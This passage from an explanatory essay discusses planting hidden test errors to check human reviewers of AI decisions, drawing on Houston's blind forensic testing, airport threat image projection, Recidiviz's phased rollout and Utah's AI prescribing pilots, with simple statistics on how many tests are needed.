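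A perfect score also depends on what the testers accept as a right answer. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report on 51 firearms cases up to June 2021. Examiners never matched items from different guns and never ruled out a true match. But they called 225 of the 529 comparisons with a known answer inconclusive, including 31% of pairs from the same gun and 74% of pairs from different guns.

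The laboratory accepts "inconclusive" when the marks are too poor to support a conclusion, and it had deliberately included some poor evidence. That is reasonable, but a suspect whose gun did not fire the bullet needs an examiner to say so. An agency testing people who review AI decisions would face the same problem if reviewers could refer difficult files to a supervisor. It should decide beforehand whether a referral counts as catching the error, because a reviewer could otherwise get a perfect score by referring every file.

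### Cost, and why few laboratories copied Houston

Supplies for the fake cases cost about $30,000 in 2018, nearly all of it for blood samples. The laboratory spent about $28,000 that year on the proficiency tests its accreditation requires, in which analysts know they are being tested.

Staff time probably costs more. Five people in the quality division contribute, and Hundl and colleagues think a programme needs at least two people working on it full time. They don't report salaries or the value of the hours analysts spend on the extra cases.

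Neuman and colleagues knew of few other laboratories that had introduced blind testing and published the results. Cost is a common objection, and laboratories can skip hidden tests without losing accreditation. Houston also relied heavily on the police for old evidence, access to their computer systems and officers' names. And laboratories have to keep the people invented for test cases out of national DNA and fingerprint databases.

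Declared tests are cheaper than hidden ones, but they are a poor substitute. Hundl and colleagues cite a national study from 1977 in which laboratories received some samples openly as tests and others disguised as ordinary work. The laboratories made more false positive and false negative errors on the disguised samples. The study is old, but it supports the suspicion that people take more care when they know someone is checking.

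Hidden tests also have a legal use. American judges who decide whether to admit scientific evidence may consider the method's error rate, and *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* argues that Houston's programme will eventually produce an error rate for each discipline as the laboratory practises it. Colorado's employers could similarly use test results if they had to defend their recruiters' independence.

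Fake AI decisions should be easier to make than fake physical evidence, because a benefits file has no physical properties to imitate. The agency would mainly have to make sure that the fake decisions didn't trigger real payments or letters.

### Weapons that exist only on the screen

Many airports use threat image projection, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. Software adds a stored picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it, which gives the airport a detection rate. The idea is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 discussion of radar operators and factory inspectors.

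The inserted pictures should improve detection as well as measure it, because screeners see weapons more often and learn whether they were right. This combination helped people find rare targets in Wolfe and colleagues' experiments.

The gain at real checkpoints is harder to measure because an airport knows how many inserted weapons its screeners missed but not how many real ones. If their score on inserted weapons rises from 70% to 85%, they may have become better at finding weapons, or they may only have learned to recognise the inserted pictures. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some of the pictures look artificial, which could undermine the method. An airport could measure the benefit better by withholding the pictures from a random group of screeners and then sending people through every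 checkpoint with realistic dummy weapons.

Reliable scores for individual screeners require a lot of data. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results over time and using a large library of pictures that represent what screeners are supposed to find. A screener who reports 16 of 20 inserted weapons scores 80%, but her true detection rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. If she reports 160 of 200, the range narrows to between 74% and 85%. The airport also has to count her false alarms, because a screener who stopped every bag would score 100%.

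Inserted pictures could also help set workload limits. The EU lets screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over a session. An airport with enough data could compare detection rates in the fifth and twentieth minutes.

### How many tests are enough

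Suppose a reviewer catches all 60 errors that her agency has planted. If she missed 5% of such errors on average, her chance of catching 60 in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. So her true miss rate is below 5% with 95% confidence, the same limit that the 3/*q* rule for audits gives. If she misses three of the 60, the limit rises to about 12%.

The same calculation shows how much Houston's clean record is worth in each section. The table leaves out the tests that analysts spotted.

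| Section | Unspotted tests, all satisfactory | True error rate probably below |
|---|---|---|
| Blood and urine | 368 | 0.8% |
| Drugs | 253 | 1.2% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 106 | 2.8% |
| Firearms | 22 | 13% |
| DNA and body fluids | 16 | 17% |
| Phones and computers | 10 | 26% |

Both sections have a perfect score. The result for blood is impressive, but the result for phones is compatible with an error in one of every four cases. The limits on the error rate apply only to cases about as difficult as the fake ones.

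A random audit measures something else, the share of real errors that remain after review. If a share *p* of decisions is wrong, the chance that an audit of *n* decisions will include at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of decisions are wrong, an audit of 20 decisions has an 18% chance of including at least one error, compared with 95% for an audit of 300. Finding no errors in 20 decisions therefore gives a manager very little evidence that the error rate is below 1%.

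Planting errors is a much more efficient way to detect that review has stopped working than auditing finished decisions. In the benefits example, careful review catches 80% of errors and leaves 0.4% of decisions wrong, while quick looks catch 20% and leave 1.6% wrong. An audit of 300 finished decisions would find about one error on average after careful review and about five after quick looks, a difference that chance could easily obscure. With 60 planted errors, a careful reviewer would catch about 48 and a hurried one about 12. Reviewing those 60 files carefully takes six hours, while reworking 300 decisions for an audit takes at least 30.

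The audit is still worth doing because it can find mistakes that nobody thought to plant. An agency that can run only small audits should add up the results over several months before drawing conclusions, provided the system hasn't changed in the meantime.

### Recidiviz's four phases

An organisation can use hidden tests and audits to judge when it is safe to review less. Recidiviz, a nonprofit that builds software for prisons and probation services, plans to do this. One of its tools records meetings between officers and the people they supervise, then turns the recordings into notes. If the software records a denial of drug use as an admission, the person could lose their freedom.

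*How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) describes the phases. Recidiviz's own trained reviewers check the notes, as do the officers who use them.

| Phase | Officers using the tool | Weekly limit on meetings | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 20 | All, within two working days |
| 2 | Up to 5 | 50 | All, with an AI evaluator running in parallel |
| 3 | Up to 10 | 200 | 10%, including everything flagged |
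| 4 | Up to 20 | None | A "statistically meaningful" sample, with AI evaluation of everything |

The limits on meetings keep the work within the capacity of the reviewers, who read 20 sets of notes a week in the first phase, 50 in the second and about 20 in the third, unless the software flags more.

Recidiviz grades serious errors separately from minor ones, such as a wrong timestamp. Both error rates must fall below a threshold before the tool moves to the next phase, and the thresholds get stricter with each phase. Separate rates are better than a single accuracy figure, which could improve while serious errors became more common.

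The third phase provides little evidence. If 1% of notes contain a serious error, reviewers reading all 50 sets a week would have a 95% chance of seeing one within about six weeks. At 20 a week, they would need about 15 weeks, and longer if many of those 20 were flagged notes rather than random ones. The AI evaluator may detect a problem sooner because it reads far more, but it learned what to look for from the human reviewers. It could miss a new kind of error, which would then go unnoticed until somebody happened to read an affected note.

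A "sustained spike in errors" sends the tool back to the previous phase. Inagaki doesn't say how large the spike must be or how long it must last. Going back one phase from general release would mean human review of 10% of the notes, and full review would return only if the tool went back twice.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot with the company Nolla Health that lets an AI diagnose acne and prescribe creams and gels without a doctor's appointment. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans her face with her phone. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages.

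For the first 100 patients, two doctors must independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it. From then until the 500th patient, the AI prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. In the final stage, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involved a side effect or that the AI referred to a person. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, no serious adverse events and written permission from the state.

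These conditions are clear, but 100 patients are too few to establish much. If doctors agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10%. If none of the 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be almost 3%, and even 500 patients without serious harm can't rule out a rate of 0.5%. That risk may be acceptable for acne creams, but it wouldn't be for heart drugs.

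Automation bias could also inflate the agreement rate if doctors see the AI's prescription before deciding for themselves. The company could have them choose a treatment first, or insert some wrong prescriptions that software would block before they reached a pharmacy. Neither Inagaki nor Utah's public description of the pilot mentions planting errors to test the reviewers.

Utah says more clearly than Recidiviz what would restore full review. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach pauses the AI's independent prescribing and returns every case to a doctor. The company must report such an event within 24 hours.

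That list covers sudden disasters better than slow decline. It includes no agreement rate below which full review would return, so it is unclear what would happen if the rate fell from 96% to 88% in the final stage. The state might also be slow to notice the drop. If Nolla treated 200 patients a month, doctors would review a random 20. At that pace they would take 15 months to review 300, but Nolla's agreement with the state lasts only 12.

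An earlier Utah pilot suggests that the state is willing to tighten its conditions. Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The company could originally ask to end full review after 250 prescriptions, little more than one per drug, but it now needs 250 in each group of medicines. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the company's doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, which is too low to pass Nolla's 95% test.

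### Objections to planted errors

Reviewers may recognise the tests and take more care over them, which would inflate their scores. Houston's 6% recognition rate is low enough to leave the results useful, but achieving it took years of practice and a reward for staff who reported recognising a test. An agency should exclude recognised tests from its results, so it needs to plant a few more than the statistics require.

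The tests also take time, which an overloaded office has little of. The benefits reviewer can read 70 files a day carefully. At Houston's rate, three or four of these would be tests, which would take her about 20 minutes a day, and she would finish 60 tests in about 17 working days. That seems manageable. An office too busy to spare the time probably needs the results more than most.

At that rate she would see more planted errors than real ones. This should help keep her alert, but her score would measure only how well she reviews while the tests are running. If the agency stops the tests after a good result, her detection rate may fall, and nobody will be measuring it.

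Testers can plant only the errors they have thought of. Someone at Michigan's unemployment agency who thought it was correct to average quarterly wages would not have planted an averaged wage as an error. Appeals, complaints and random audits can supply better examples, especially if the auditors work from original evidence such as payslips and don't have to follow the agency's rules. The agency should add new kinds of error to its tests as these sources reveal them.

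### Who should run the tests and pay for them

Managers under pressure can cancel the tests. This saves money immediately and doesn't hurt the office's reported performance, since the tests are what would have revealed a decline. A manager whose bonus depends on clearing a queue has another reason to dislike the tests.

Houston partly solves this by keeping the quality division separate from the sections it tests, so a head of toxicology with a backlog can't order the division to stop. But the division still answers to the laboratory's senior management, and Hundl and colleagues stress that the programme depends on continued support from managers, the police and the city. Because no accreditation rule requires the programme, a less sympathetic director could presumably end it.

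Recidiviz both builds the tool and decides when to reduce review. Its nonprofit status may lessen the temptation to cut corners, but Inagaki describes nothing that would stop future managers from changing the phases.

Nolla has less freedom to cut review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to follow the safeguards in its approved proposal, and any change needs the written consent of all the parties, including the state's licensing division. State law also requires the office to audit the company during the pilot, and outside firms and academic groups check its records. Nolla therefore can't drop the doctors' reviews just because they have become expensive. The state could still agree to weaken them, or it could run short of auditors.

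We have little direct evidence about which of these arrangements survives a budget cut. The safest design is probably for a regulator, or an auditor it appoints, to choose the cases and run the tests. Testing should be funded by a fee that the reviewing organisation can't reduce, perhaps a fixed amount per decision so that testing grows with volume. The organisation's own staff would still have to help make the cases realistic, as Houston's police did.

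Permission to review less could also depend on recent test results. Suppose a benefits agency may skip human review of low-risk claims only if its reviewers caught at least 54 of the last 60 planted errors and all 60 date from the past three months. If a manager cancels the tests, the permission expires and people must review every claim again, which would cost the agency far more than running the tests.
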